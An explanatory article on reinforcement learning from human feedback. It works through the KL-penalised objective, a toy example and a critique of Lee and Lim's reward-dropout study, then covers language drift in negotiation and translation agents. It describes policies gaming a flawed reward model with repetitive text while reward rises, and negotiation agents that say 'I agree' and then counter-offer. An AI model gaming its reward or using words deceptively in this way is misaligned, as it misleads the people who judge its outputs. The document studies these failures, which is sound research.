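# Whether starting from a pretrained model prevents degenerate text in reinforcement learning from human feedback

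## Starting weights, the reference model and degenerate text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for whole pieces of text. People compare outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its text scores higher. Developers almost always start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict ordinary text, and they usually add a penalty for moving away from it. Both practices ought to keep the text readable, but they nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which one does. A 2024 study investigated this by training the same network, GPT-2, from random weights and from pretrained weights.

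### How a language model writes and how reward changes it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats this loop as a decision process in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts.

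Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, over a very large body of text, to make each token that actually came next more probable. A network with random weights has not learned which tokens are likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size used by the 2023 Llama models, any particular 20-token sentence would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰ if every token were equally likely. After pretraining, ordinary sentences have most of the probability. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes that next-token training at scale gives models skills that nobody trained for specifically, such as translation and summarising, but also leads them to reproduce the insults and falsehoods of Internet text.

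Reward training updates the same weights using a different signal. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with an average. It then makes tokens in above-average outputs more likely and tokens in below-average outputs less likely. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the score usually covers the whole output, so a good sentence with one odd phrase gets a single number. The updates come only from text the policy has generated.

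### Two jobs for one model

A pretrained model can have two roles in RLHF. It can supply the starting weights, which are the policy's weights before the first reward update. It can also serve as the reference model, a frozen network, with the policy penalised for moving away from its probabilities. Usually one model does both. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, and optimisation starts from that same model. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations include the penalty as of 2026, and that the reference can instead be an earlier checkpoint from reward training.

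The starting model and the reference model don't have to be the same. A researcher can start from random weights and penalise distance from a pretrained reference, or start from pretrained weights with no penalty. This matters when interpreting experiments, because replacing the starting model and using a copy of the new one as the reference changes two things at once. If both had random weights, the penalty would keep the policy close to a model that produces noise.

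### The penalised objective and its optimum

Write π for the policy, β for the reference model, R(y) for the reward of an output y, and λ for the weight of the penalty. (Many papers use β for the weight instead.) For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R(y)] − λ · KL(π‖β), where KL(π‖β) = E[log π(y) − log β(y)].

Both averages are taken over outputs sampled from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and large when the policy puts much of its probability on text that is rare under the reference model. In practice, the training code computes the log-probability of each sampled output under both models and subtracts the reference model's from the policy's. Penalizing the KL divergence is equivalent to training on the adjusted reward R(y) − λ · log(π(y)/β(y)).

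The best possible policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Define

π*(y) = β(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of β(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs gives R(y) = λ · [log π*(y) − log β(y) + log Z]. Put that into the objective, and the terms in log β cancel:

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *EXACT* (2026) also derives uniqueness, from the strict concavity of the objective. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and says that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

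If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimum depends only on the reward, the reference model and λ. The starting weights can change the path and speed of training, but not the optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If λ is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Texts with equal reward have the same relative probabilities under π* as under the reference model, so a fluent reference model tends to give a fluent optimum.

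Without the penalty, the objective is just the mean reward, and the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, because any probability left on a lower-scoring text lowers the mean. They list reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

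Their paper also distinguishes two training failures, setting the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. Under this distinction, the reference model helps define the target, while the starting weights affect how well training approximates it.

### Three possible replies

A small example shows how much the result depends on λ. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies: a neutral one, a positive one, and one that just repeats the word "great". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. A flawed reward model scores them 0, 2 and 6.

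At λ = 1, the factors exp(R/λ) are 1, about 7.4 and about 403. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 2.948 and 0.403, and dividing each product by their sum gives the shares in the table. The last column is the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's text, a common proxy for fluency.

| Policy | Neutral | Positive | Repetitive | Mean reward | Mean log-likelihood under β |
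|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference β | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Optimum at λ = 2 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 1.34 | −0.85 |
| Optimum at λ = 1 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 2.10 | −1.47 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.5 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 5.51 | −6.18 |

With a heavy penalty, the policy mostly becomes more positive, which is presumably what the designer wanted. Halving the penalty's weight twice makes the repetitive reply dominate. The mean reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the policy was steadily improving.

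Under the optimal policy, the odds between two replies are their odds under the reference model times exp(reward gap/λ). The positive reply starts out 399 times as likely as the repetitive one but scores 4 points less, so the two are equally likely at λ = 4/ln 399, or about 0.67, and the repetitive reply is more likely below that. A pretrained reference model makes nonsense less likely, but with a small enough λ, a higher reward can outweigh any reference probability above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that, as λ approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs with nonzero probability under the reference model.

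The shares settle where every reply has the same adjusted reward, because shifting probability between replies can then no longer raise the average. At λ = 0.5, the repetitive reply has a reward of 6, minus about 3.4 for being 879 times as likely as under the reference model, which leaves 2.6. The positive reply has a reward of 2, plus 0.6 for having become less likely, which also makes 2.6. The neutral reply's adjusted reward is also 2.6.

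### Why the starting weights still matter

Real training takes a limited number of steps, each based on a limited number of samples, rather than computing π* directly. If the policy starts at β, a batch of 64 samples has about a 6% chance of containing the repetitive reply. Over 50 such batches, or 3,200 samples, the chance rises to about 96%, assuming the policy has not changed in the meantime. A short run may therefore never sample the reply that dominates the optimum at λ = 0.5, though a longer run very probably will.

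Sampling luck is only part of the explanation, because the size of each update also depends on the policy's current probabilities. In the simplest version of the algorithm, with one adjustable score per reply and exact averages instead of samples, each update changes a reply's score in proportion to the reply's current probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. Starting from β, that product is 0.477 for the positive reply and 0.005 for the repetitive one. The positive reply's score therefore rises about ninety times as fast, even though its reward is a third as large.

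If training instead starts from equal probabilities, a crude stand-in for random weights, and has no penalty, the mean reward is already 2.67. The positive reply's reward is below that, so the first update lowers its probability and sharply raises that of the repetitive reply. With the penalty restored, using λ = 1 and the pretrained reference, the positive reply becomes more likely and the repetitive one less likely, because the repetitive reply starts at 33%, far above its optimal share of 10%. In this toy case, either a pretrained start or a pretrained reference is enough to move the first update in the right direction.

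When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the penalty is zero and has no effect on the first update. It grows only as the policy moves away from the reference, but it keeps acting for as long as training continues. The protection from the starting weights wears off. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest reward is still the one that gives only the repetitive reply, and starting from a pretrained model only delays reaching it. In a real network the delay may be short, because outputs share weights, and rewarding one repetitive text can make others more likely, even if the policy has never written them.

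Reward training can miss good outputs, as well as bad ones, when the policy rarely produces them. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the need for pretraining before reward training to the size of the vocabulary and the complexity of text, since a policy that almost never writes a sensible sentence gives the reward model nothing sensible to reinforce. Even a capable model can have this problem on an unfamiliar task. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two starting points for training Llama 3.1 8B to write formal models of business processes. The run that skipped supervised fine-tuning on the task ended 0.262 points lower in syntactic quality. The paper attributes this to candidates that were all so poor that ranking them against one another produced noise instead of a useful training signal. That run could still learn to write simple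 process models, which did not depend on knowing the format.

The starting weights do affect the end point when there is no penalty and many outputs tie for the top reward, because the optimum is then not unique. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, for rewards of either 0 or 1 and under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. If the neutral and positive replies get a reward of 1 and the repetitive reply gets 0, the optimum closest to β splits roughly 60 to 40 between the neutral and positive replies. From an equal start, it splits 50 to 50. The proof treats each update as keeping only the successful samples and refitting the policy to them, which ordinary gradient steps on a large network only approximate.

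Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new tasks lowered those scores much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to training on the policy's own samples rather than to the KL penalty.

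This does not contradict the claim that unpenalised training must collapse, because the rewards are of different kinds. A pass-or-fail check gives the same score to many texts, including plenty of fluent ones, so a policy can reach the maximum score while staying varied. A learned reward model gives nearly every text a slightly different score, so there is usually a single highest-scoring text. Without a penalty, the optimal policy is then to produce only that text, wherever training starts. Benchmark accuracy is also only indirect evidence about fluency.

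### Kinds of degeneration

Lambert describes models trained too far on a reward as producing nonsense, repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Degeneration is the general term for such losses of quality, and its different forms need different checks.

Repetition is the easiest form of degenerate text to spot. The policy loops within one output or keeps returning to the same rewarded phrase. Drift of meaning can be harder to see, because the policy may still write grammatical sentences in ordinary words, but use those words in ways that earn reward and no longer match what people mean by them. Loss of variety is visible only in a large sample of outputs, where each may read well but all are nearly the same.

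Joint decline describes a training run rather than a single text. The reward and the likelihood of the text both fall, so the policy loses fluency without gaining reward. The 2024 study calls this bi-objective degeneration. It differs from overoptimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, as happens from top to bottom of the table above.

The formula for J limits the possible causes of joint decline. At the reference model the penalty is zero, so J equals the reference's mean reward. The optimum has a J at least as high, and because the penalty can never raise J, its mean reward must be at least as high too. So if a policy starts as a copy of the reference and ends with a lower mean reward, it has not reached the optimum, whatever the value of λ. The decline then comes from a problem in the training itself, such as noisy samples or steps that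 were too large.

### Pareto improvement and the measurement of fluency

With two goals, it is not always clear which of two policies is better. One policy is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. If the goals are reward and mean log-likelihood, the reference model scores 0.804 and −0.680. A policy that gives the neutral reply 59% of the time and the positive reply 41% scores 0.82 and −0.678, a small Pareto improvement that comes from dropping the repetitive reply. The optima in the table are not Pareto improvements on the reference, since each has higher reward but lower likelihood. A policy that gives the neutral reply 80% of the time, the positive reply 15% and the repetitive reply 5% shows joint decline, since its scores of 0.60 and −0.89 are both worse than the reference model's.

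These comparisons are only as reliable as their measure of fluency. Researchers usually take the log-probability that a language model assigns to the text and divide it by the number of tokens, since longer texts are less probable whatever their quality. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The measure takes little compute, and text to which a good model assigns very low probability is often broken, but predictable text is not necessarily good.

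In the example with three replies, a policy that always gives the neutral reply has a mean log-likelihood of −0.51, which is higher than the −0.68 of the reference's own samples. A policy can therefore score as more fluent than the reference after losing all variety. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues list entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and the frequency of repetitions alongside perplexity as signs of collapse. They also note that a language model's most likely output is frequently a poor one.

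The measure can also give loops misleadingly good scores. A model may assign a very low probability to the start of a loop but, after a few repetitions, a high probability to each further one, so the per-token average improves as the loop continues. Conversely, good writing can score poorly if its subject or dialect was rare in the measuring model's training data.

If the model used to score the text is also the reference model in the penalty, training has been optimising part of that score, so a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. A separate language model avoids some of this problem, though it will miss many of the same problems in the text. Human readers are still better at checking whether the words mean what they used to.

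## A direct test with random and pretrained GPT-2

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF*, used the same rewards to train GPT-2 starting from either random or pretrained weights. Without their proposed training method, the reward and the likelihood of the policy's text both fell when training started from random weights. Both were less likely to fall together when training started from pretrained weights, but they still did when the reward favoured negative sentiment. Lee and Lim suggest that earlier RLHF studies avoided this problem, "albeit unintentionally", by starting from pretrained models.

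The comparison takes up one figure and three paragraphs of a paper mainly about reward dropout, a method that learns only from the highest-scoring texts in each batch. It does keep the reference model fixed when the starting weights change, because a pretrained GPT-2 measures the likelihood in every run.

### Models and training text

Each run uses three networks. A frozen, pretrained *behaviour model* generates all the training text and also serves as the reference model. The reward model scores how well a text fits a chosen attribute. It is a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained network that Google designed to analyse text rather than generate it. The third network, the policy, is the only one whose weights change.

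Lee and Lim used six attributes: negative and positive sentiment from Yelp reviews, and four topics (world, sport, business, and science and technology) from the news collection AG News. For each attribute, they picked 50,000 texts at random and kept the first four words of each. The behaviour model continued each opening in ten different ways, up to a total of 30 tokens, which gave about half a million training texts per attribute. They sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so the training text is more predictable than the behaviour model's ordinary output. Training ran for five passes through the data, usually in batches of 64.

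In the main experiments, the behaviour model is Meta's OPT-6.7B, and the policies range from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the comparison of starting weights, the policy and the behaviour model are both GPT2-124M, the smallest GPT-2, so the pretrained policy starts as a copy of the behaviour model.

In ordinary RLHF, the policy learns from its own text. Here it learns from another model's text, which is called off-policy training. Lee and Lim chose this because a model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose the rarer parts of its distribution, and because they consider on-policy updates unstable. The choice limits what the experiment can show about degeneration, because the reward model scores the policy's own text only for evaluation. If the policy writes nonsense that the reward model overrates, it cannot learn from that score to write more of it.

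### How reward dropout works

For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. The behaviour model continues a batch of four-word openings.
2. The reward model scores each text, and the algorithm adds the log of the text's probability under the behaviour model. The result is r(y) = R(y) + ln β(y), which Lee and Lim call the bi-objective reward.
3. The algorithm sorts the batch by r and sets r to zero for every text below a threshold.
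4. For each text it computes the gradient of ln π(y), the change in the weights that would make the text more probable under the policy, and multiplies it by r.
5. It moves the policy's weights along the average of these products.

A text with r = 0 has no effect on the update. In the experiments, the threshold is a quantile of the batch. At 0.8, the algorithm drops the lowest 80% of texts, which leaves about 13 of 64, and at 0.95 it leaves about three.

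Earlier work had already sorted texts by reward. The preprint of this work, *Reward Dropout Improves Control* (Lee and Lim, 2023), cites Quark, an algorithm by Lu, Welleck and colleagues that uses quantised rewards to make a language model unlearn toxic or repetitive text.

As a control, Lee and Lim also tried random dropout, which sets r to zero for randomly chosen texts. They compared both methods to training without dropout.

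### Scores with and without dropout

The main results are sums of two numbers, the mean reward of the policy's text and its mean likelihood under the behaviour model, which Lee and Lim call accuracy. These are the sums for GPT2-124M with OPT-6.7B as the behaviour model:

| Texts dropped | Negative | Positive | World | Sport | Business | Sci/tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.545 | 0.880 | 0.506 | 0.615 |
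| Random 80% | 0.618 | 0.890 | 0.531 | 0.878 | 0.479 | 0.637 |
| Lowest 20% | 0.812 | 1.048 | 0.677 | 0.875 | 0.597 | 0.702 |
| Lowest 80% | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.782 | 0.912 | 0.762 | 0.766 |

Dropping the lowest-scoring texts helps, but dropping texts at random does not. For positive sentiment, the mildest dropout works best. Lee and Lim attribute this to the Yelp labels, which class neutral reviews as either positive or negative, so the reward model learns to classify neutral text as positive.

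They report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. The random-dropout rows give a rough idea of the noise, because discarding texts at random should make little difference. At every random dropout rate they tried, the sums stay within 0.031 of the result without dropout. Dropping the lowest 80% gains far more than that on five attributes, between 0.127 and 0.294, but only 0.032 on sport.

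A larger problem is that a higher sum does not prove a Pareto improvement, which requires that neither score fall. If the reward rose by 0.3 and the likelihood fell by 0.1, the sum would still rise. Only the training curves, which plot the two scores separately, can show whether either score fell.

The method also helped larger policies. With the lowest 80% dropped, the sum averaged over the six attributes rose from 0.82 to 0.93 for GPT2-774M, from 0.63 to 0.69 for XGLM-1.7B, and from 0.51 to 0.76 for OPT-6.7B. For GPT2-124M, it rose from 0.68 to 0.86. Lee and Lim trained only the last layer of XGLM and OPT to save memory. They conclude that smaller models benefit more, but OPT-6.7B, the largest model, gained the most by this average.

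Two of the 24 comparisons, business text from GPT2-774M and science text from XGLM-1.7B, went slightly the other way. Lee and Lim suggest catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training, as the cause, and add in a footnote that both scores declined steadily from the beginning. If the footnote describes these runs, as its placement suggests, both scores can also decline when a pretrained policy is trained with reward dropout.

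Lee and Lim also tested the method on a harder attribute, using a dataset of harmful and harmless replies from the AI company Anthropic. The reward model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the policies were Falcon-1B, Pythia-2.7B, GPT-J-6B and Mistral-7B. They trained the policies with and without dropout, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Dropout only slightly raised the reward and METEOR, which measures a text's overlap with a reference text. It did not raise two similar measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L. They attribute these results to the reward model, which often misjudged whether a reply was harmful, and call this dependence on the reward model a key challenge for the method.

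### Random and pretrained starting weights

The evidence on starting weights is a set of curves that plot both scores by epoch (one pass through the data). According to the legend, the runs without dropout weight each text by R + ln β − ln π, while the dropout runs omit the −ln π term.

| Starting weights | Weight on each text | Texts used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | R + ln β − ln π | All | Both scores fall |
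| Random | R + ln β | Top 20%, 10% or 5% | Both scores rise |
| Pretrained | R + ln β − ln π | All | Joint decline less likely, but present for negative sentiment |
| Pretrained | R + ln β | Top 20%, 10% or 5% | Better than without dropout |

The two runs without dropout isolate the effect of pretraining because they differ only in their starting weights. They support the claim that a pretrained start makes joint decline less likely in this setup, but it is hard to say how much less likely with six attributes and no repeated seeds. The negative-sentiment result could be a stable property of that task or an unlucky run.

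A decline from random weights is also hard to interpret. An untrained network has no fluency to lose, so the result looks more like a failure to learn language than a loss of it. If the network's text is noise, the likelihood starts close to the lowest possible value, and any fall must be small or follow an earlier rise. If the network repeats one token, the likelihood could start misleadingly high, as it does for any long loop.

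The published sample texts come from a policy that started as pretrained GPT-2, so they don't show how a policy that started from random weights writes. One reads "The chicken is so delicious, it's a big one." The same sentences appear in the preprint, where all the benchmark runs started from pretrained weights. The only test with human readers is also in the preprint, a survey of 17 people. They picked out the generated text correctly less than half the time, and over 70% of them labelled its sentiment and topic correctly. These results are modest evidence that dropout leaves a pretrained policy readable, but the survey did not cover policies that started from random weights.

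The preprint includes an earlier version of the comparison, with a different result. Lee and Lim trained GPT-2 to write about sport, starting from random and from pretrained weights. From random weights, the reward and the likelihood both rose at first, and then the reward fell while the likelihood kept rising. They interpreted this as a trade-off between the two goals. They don't describe both scores falling together in any of the runs, including those without dropout.

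The preprint lists different settings from the later version, including a learning rate ten times as high, texts half as long and four times as many epochs. Its algorithm also weights each text only by its reward, a number between 0 and 1, with no −ln π term whether or not dropout is on. The later version, which reports joint decline, added this term to the runs without dropout. The term may not have caused the decline, but its addition makes it harder to attribute the decline to random initialization alone.

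### The condition at the optimum

Lee and Lim explain the decline with a theorem about where training stops. The criticisms of it below are analysis based on the published formulas, not findings of theirs. Their objective is the penalised objective J with λ = 1, whose gradient is

∇J = E[(R(y) + ln β(y) − ln π(y)) · ∇ ln π(y)],

averaged over texts from the policy. They call the expression in the inner brackets the total reward, and argue that the gradient is zero only when the total reward is zero for every text:

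R(y) + ln β(y) − ln π(y) = 0.

This is too strict. The policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇ ln π(y) over text sampled from the policy is zero. If every text gets the same total reward c, the gradient is c times that average, which is zero for any c. Lee and Lim use the zero average in their appendix to cancel a term when deriving the gradient.

At the true optimum, the constant is ln Z, where Z is the sum that normalises the optimal policy. In the example with three replies and λ = 1, Z is 3.95, so every reply has a total reward of ln 3.95, or 1.37. For the neutral reply, this is 0 + ln 0.600 − ln 0.152.

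In the preprint, Lee and Lim get zero by assuming that Z equals 1, but they also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any positive reward would then make Z greater than 1, so both assumptions hold only if every reward is zero.

The mistake matters because their later argument depends on whether the total reward is above or below zero. Subtracting 1.37 from every reward in the example would make the theorem's condition true at the optimum without changing the optimal policy. On-policy training depends on how much rewards differ between texts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the related result that the RLHF objective is flat if the reward model induces low reward variance, however accurate that model is.

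### The condition for improving both scores

The justification for dropout is a further theorem, which states that a Pareto improvement requires

R(y) + ln β(y) > 0 for every text.

Lee and Lim reason that ln π(y) is never positive, so this condition keeps the total reward above zero and the policy keeps improving. At best, that reasoning would show that the condition is sufficient, but the theorem is that it is necessary.

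The three replies show that the condition is not necessary for a Pareto improvement. R + ln β is −0.51 for the neutral reply, 1.08 for the positive one and −0.91 for the repetitive one, so the condition fails for two of the three. Yet the 59-to-41 mix of neutral and positive replies is a Pareto improvement on the reference model.

The condition is also not sufficient. Adding 10 to every reward makes it true for all three replies. But a policy that always gives the neutral reply already has the highest possible likelihood, so adding a constant to the rewards cannot make it possible to improve both scores.

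In the same example, dropout with a threshold of zero keeps only the positive reply, and a policy trained until it stops changing gives that reply every time. Compared with the reference model, its mean reward rises from 0.80 to 2.00, but its mean log-likelihood falls from −0.68 to −0.92, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The designer might well be happy with it anyway, since it never gives the repetitive reply. Lee and Lim describe dropout as guaranteeing updates towards Pareto improvement, though they acknowledge that this does not ensure convergence to a Pareto-efficient policy.

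### The scale of the likelihood

Whether real texts meet the condition depends heavily on how one measures likelihood. Suppose the behaviour model writes 26 tokens after a four-word opening and gives each a probability of 0.5, which is high for ordinary text. The log-probability of the continuation is then 26 × ln 0.5, or about −18. The reward is at most 1, so R + ln β is at most about −17, but the condition requires it to be positive. Only a text with a total probability above 1/e, or about 37%, could meet it.

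Lee and Lim do not specify how they scaled the likelihood, but they appear to have averaged it over tokens. The 26-token continuation has a total probability of about 15 in a billion, which would be too small to show in the reported sums. If the reward is a class probability, as in the preprint, the highest sum of 1.15 requires a mean likelihood of at least 0.15. The success of dropout also suggests averaging. With whole-text log-probabilities, r would be negative for nearly every text, including those that pass the threshold, and the algorithm would make even the best texts less probable.

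Averaging over tokens makes the condition easy enough to meet, since the text above would need a reward of only 0.69, but it also changes the objective. If all texts have 26 tokens, dividing both ln β and ln π by 26 is the same as lowering λ from 1 to 1/26, which makes the penalty much weaker. If only ln β were divided, the result would no longer be a KL penalty.

The formal definition of a Pareto improvement has a further problem. It uses the mean of β(y) rather than the mean of ln β(y), and a mean of probabilities barely penalises nonsense. For example, a policy could give the neutral reply 86.6% of the time, the repetitive reply (which repeats the word "great") 13.4% of the time, and the positive reply never. Its mean reward would equal the reference model's, 0.804, and its mean probability would be slightly higher, 0.5197 against 0.5192, so it would count as a Pareto improvement. The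 mean log-likelihood reflects the damage much better, falling from −0.68 to −1.37.

### What could make both scores fall

According to Lee and Lim, both scores fall without dropout because the policy lowers its probabilities to increase −ln π, and R + ln β must fall by as much as −ln π rises. This explanation does not easily account for the random start, which is the most important case for it to explain.

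J is the sum of the mean reward, the mean of ln β and the policy's entropy. A policy that gives every token nearly equal probability has almost the highest entropy possible. If its mean reward and mean ln β both fall, its entropy cannot rise enough to compensate, so J falls. Because training is meant to raise J, this would point to a fault in the updates rather than a conflict between reward and likelihood. The inference is uncertain because an untrained GPT-2 may not be close to uniform, and the curves may show mean probability rather than mean log-probability.

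The published update rule doesn't predict the fall either. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform policy gives a 26-token continuation a log-probability of about −281. With ln β at −18, the total reward is about 263 plus the reward itself, which adds at most 1. The update multiplies the gradient by this large positive total, which makes the text more probable under the policy. A random policy without dropout should therefore start by learning to imitate the behaviour model, almost regardless of the reward.

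The details of the implementation could change this. The paper's off-policy formula multiplies each update by π(y)/β(y) to correct for learning from another model's text, but the step-by-step algorithm omits this ratio. Lee and Lim mention clipping it at 1, which suggests that they used it in at least some runs. For the uniform policy, the ratio would be around e⁻²⁶³, so training would barely change the policy. Alternatively, the code may have increased −ln π directly on the behaviour model's texts. That would make good text less probable and could lower both scores, much as they describe, but it would not be the gradient of J.

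So the difference between the runs from random weights with and without dropout has at least two possible causes, the choice of texts and the −ln π term. Random dropout would help separate them, because it discards texts without favouring good ones and, as described, also leaves out −ln π, but the curves for random weights don't include it. In the main results, where the policies appear to have started from pretrained weights, random dropout scored about the same as no dropout. This suggests that the choice of texts matters most for a pretrained policy, provided that the run without dropout included −ln π in those results too.

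### How the random start still uses pretraining

Lee and Lim conclude that dropout is most effective for policies without pretraining, "saving the effort of pretraining them." The method lets a randomly initialised policy learn, but most of what it learns comes from a pretrained model.

If the weights r are positive, the dropout update is ordinary supervised training on the behaviour model's best texts, weighted by r. A sufficiently flexible policy would give each surviving text a probability proportional to β(y) · r(y), making it a filtered copy of the behaviour model. This kind of copying is called distillation. The new policy learns from sentences written by GPT-2, which learned to write English from a large collection of web pages.

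The task is also much narrower than pretraining. The policy needs to continue four-word openings from reviews or news stories for up to 26 tokens, and the low sampling temperature has made this text especially predictable. Half a million such texts contain at most 13 million generated tokens, and dropping 80% of them leaves about 2.6 million for each pass. A small network may imitate such text quite well without being able to write much else. A policy that learns only these predictable sentences could score higher on likelihood than a pretrained policy that still writes more varied text.

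In this experiment, a pretrained model can protect fluency either by supplying the starting weights or by writing the training text, the best of which the algorithm makes more probable. Ordinary RLHF lacks the second protection because the policy learns from its own samples, which would be noise if it started from random weights. Two further runs from random weights would make the comparison more informative. One would use supervised training on all of the behaviour model's text, and the other would use neither dropout nor the −ln π term. If both produced fluent text, the joint decline would be a product of the update rule used without dropout, and the random start would only have revealed the fault.

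## Dialogue and translation agents that drifted from human language

Lee and Lim suggest that starting from pretrained models had protected earlier RLHF work from degenerate text. In the late 2010s, however, several groups trained agents that already wrote human language to succeed at a task, and their language deteriorated. These agents were small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. They had learned from a few thousand dialogues or a collection of translated talks, far less text than GPT-2 had. Researchers call the problem language drift, which *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) defines as a gradual loss of syntax and meaning when a model trains to maximise reward on a task.

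### Negotiating over books and hats

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent saw only its own values for the items, which totaled 10 points, and both agents scored zero if they failed to agree. An agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then trained by reinforcement learning against a copy of the imitation model, with its score in each negotiation as the reward.

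The researchers took two precautions to keep the language readable. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues. They also froze the partner agent, because updating both agents had made their language diverge from human language. So even in this early work, starting from human dialogue did not prevent drift when both agents kept learning.

The agent's average score against the imitation model rose from 5.4 to 7.1, while its perplexity on people's messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human text, which differs slightly from how natural its own text is, but all the agents could still hold a conversation with a person. The published comparison has no run without the supervised updates, so it is unclear how much those updates contributed.

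Even so, some phrases no longer reliably meant what they normally do. An agent that combined reinforcement learning with simulated look-ahead often wrote grammatical messages that opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners.

### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a task that makes drift easy to measure. One agent, the sender, translates French into English, the pivot language. Another, the receiver, translates that English into German. The sender is the policy whose text might degenerate. Each French sentence has a known English translation, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

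Both agents first learned to translate from TED talks. Joint training then used photograph captions that exist in all three languages, and for each caption it went as follows:

1. The sender reads the French caption and samples an English message.
2. The receiver computes the log-probability of the correct German caption given that message. This number is the sender's reward.
3. A policy-gradient update adjusts the sender according to that reward.
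4. The receiver takes a supervised step towards the correct German caption, given the message.

The last step lets the receiver adapt to whatever code the sender uses. If the sender starts writing "punk" for "child", the receiver can learn to translate "punk" as *Kind*, and the reward need not fall.

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to this reward. The first was the log-probability of the message under a separate, frozen English language model. The second, image grounding, used a frozen network that matches captions to photographs, and it raised the reward when the message fitted the right photograph. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For these results, the language model was trained on Wikipedia articles, and the scores for jointly trained agents are averages of three runs.

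| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver trained, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15, more than half its value. Training only the receiver raised the German score by 6 points without any drift, so only the last 2 points came with the loss in English.

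Success at the task went up here, unlike in the joint decline that Lee and Lim report. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times, but the German output still described an older man in black looking at the table. The researchers had capped each message at the length of the French sentence because an uncapped sender tended to repeat the same token, so the scores understate how much the English could deteriorate.

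Both additions improved the German as well as the English, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), which studies reasoning models, proves that constraining drift must lower expected reward. These results are compatible because an extra term cannot raise the best task reward a sender could reach, but a real run may stop well short of that reward or learn a code that works poorly on new captions.

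### Why grammar survived better than meaning

With the language model term, the sender's reward is

log p(German | message) + w · log p(message),

where the receiver supplies the first probability, the frozen language model supplies the second, and w sets the weight of the second. The language model sees only the message. It never sees the French, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing can score as well as a correct translation. The first term requires only that the receiver can decode the message. Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented case in which two agents convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" by sending a well-formed sentence about democracy.

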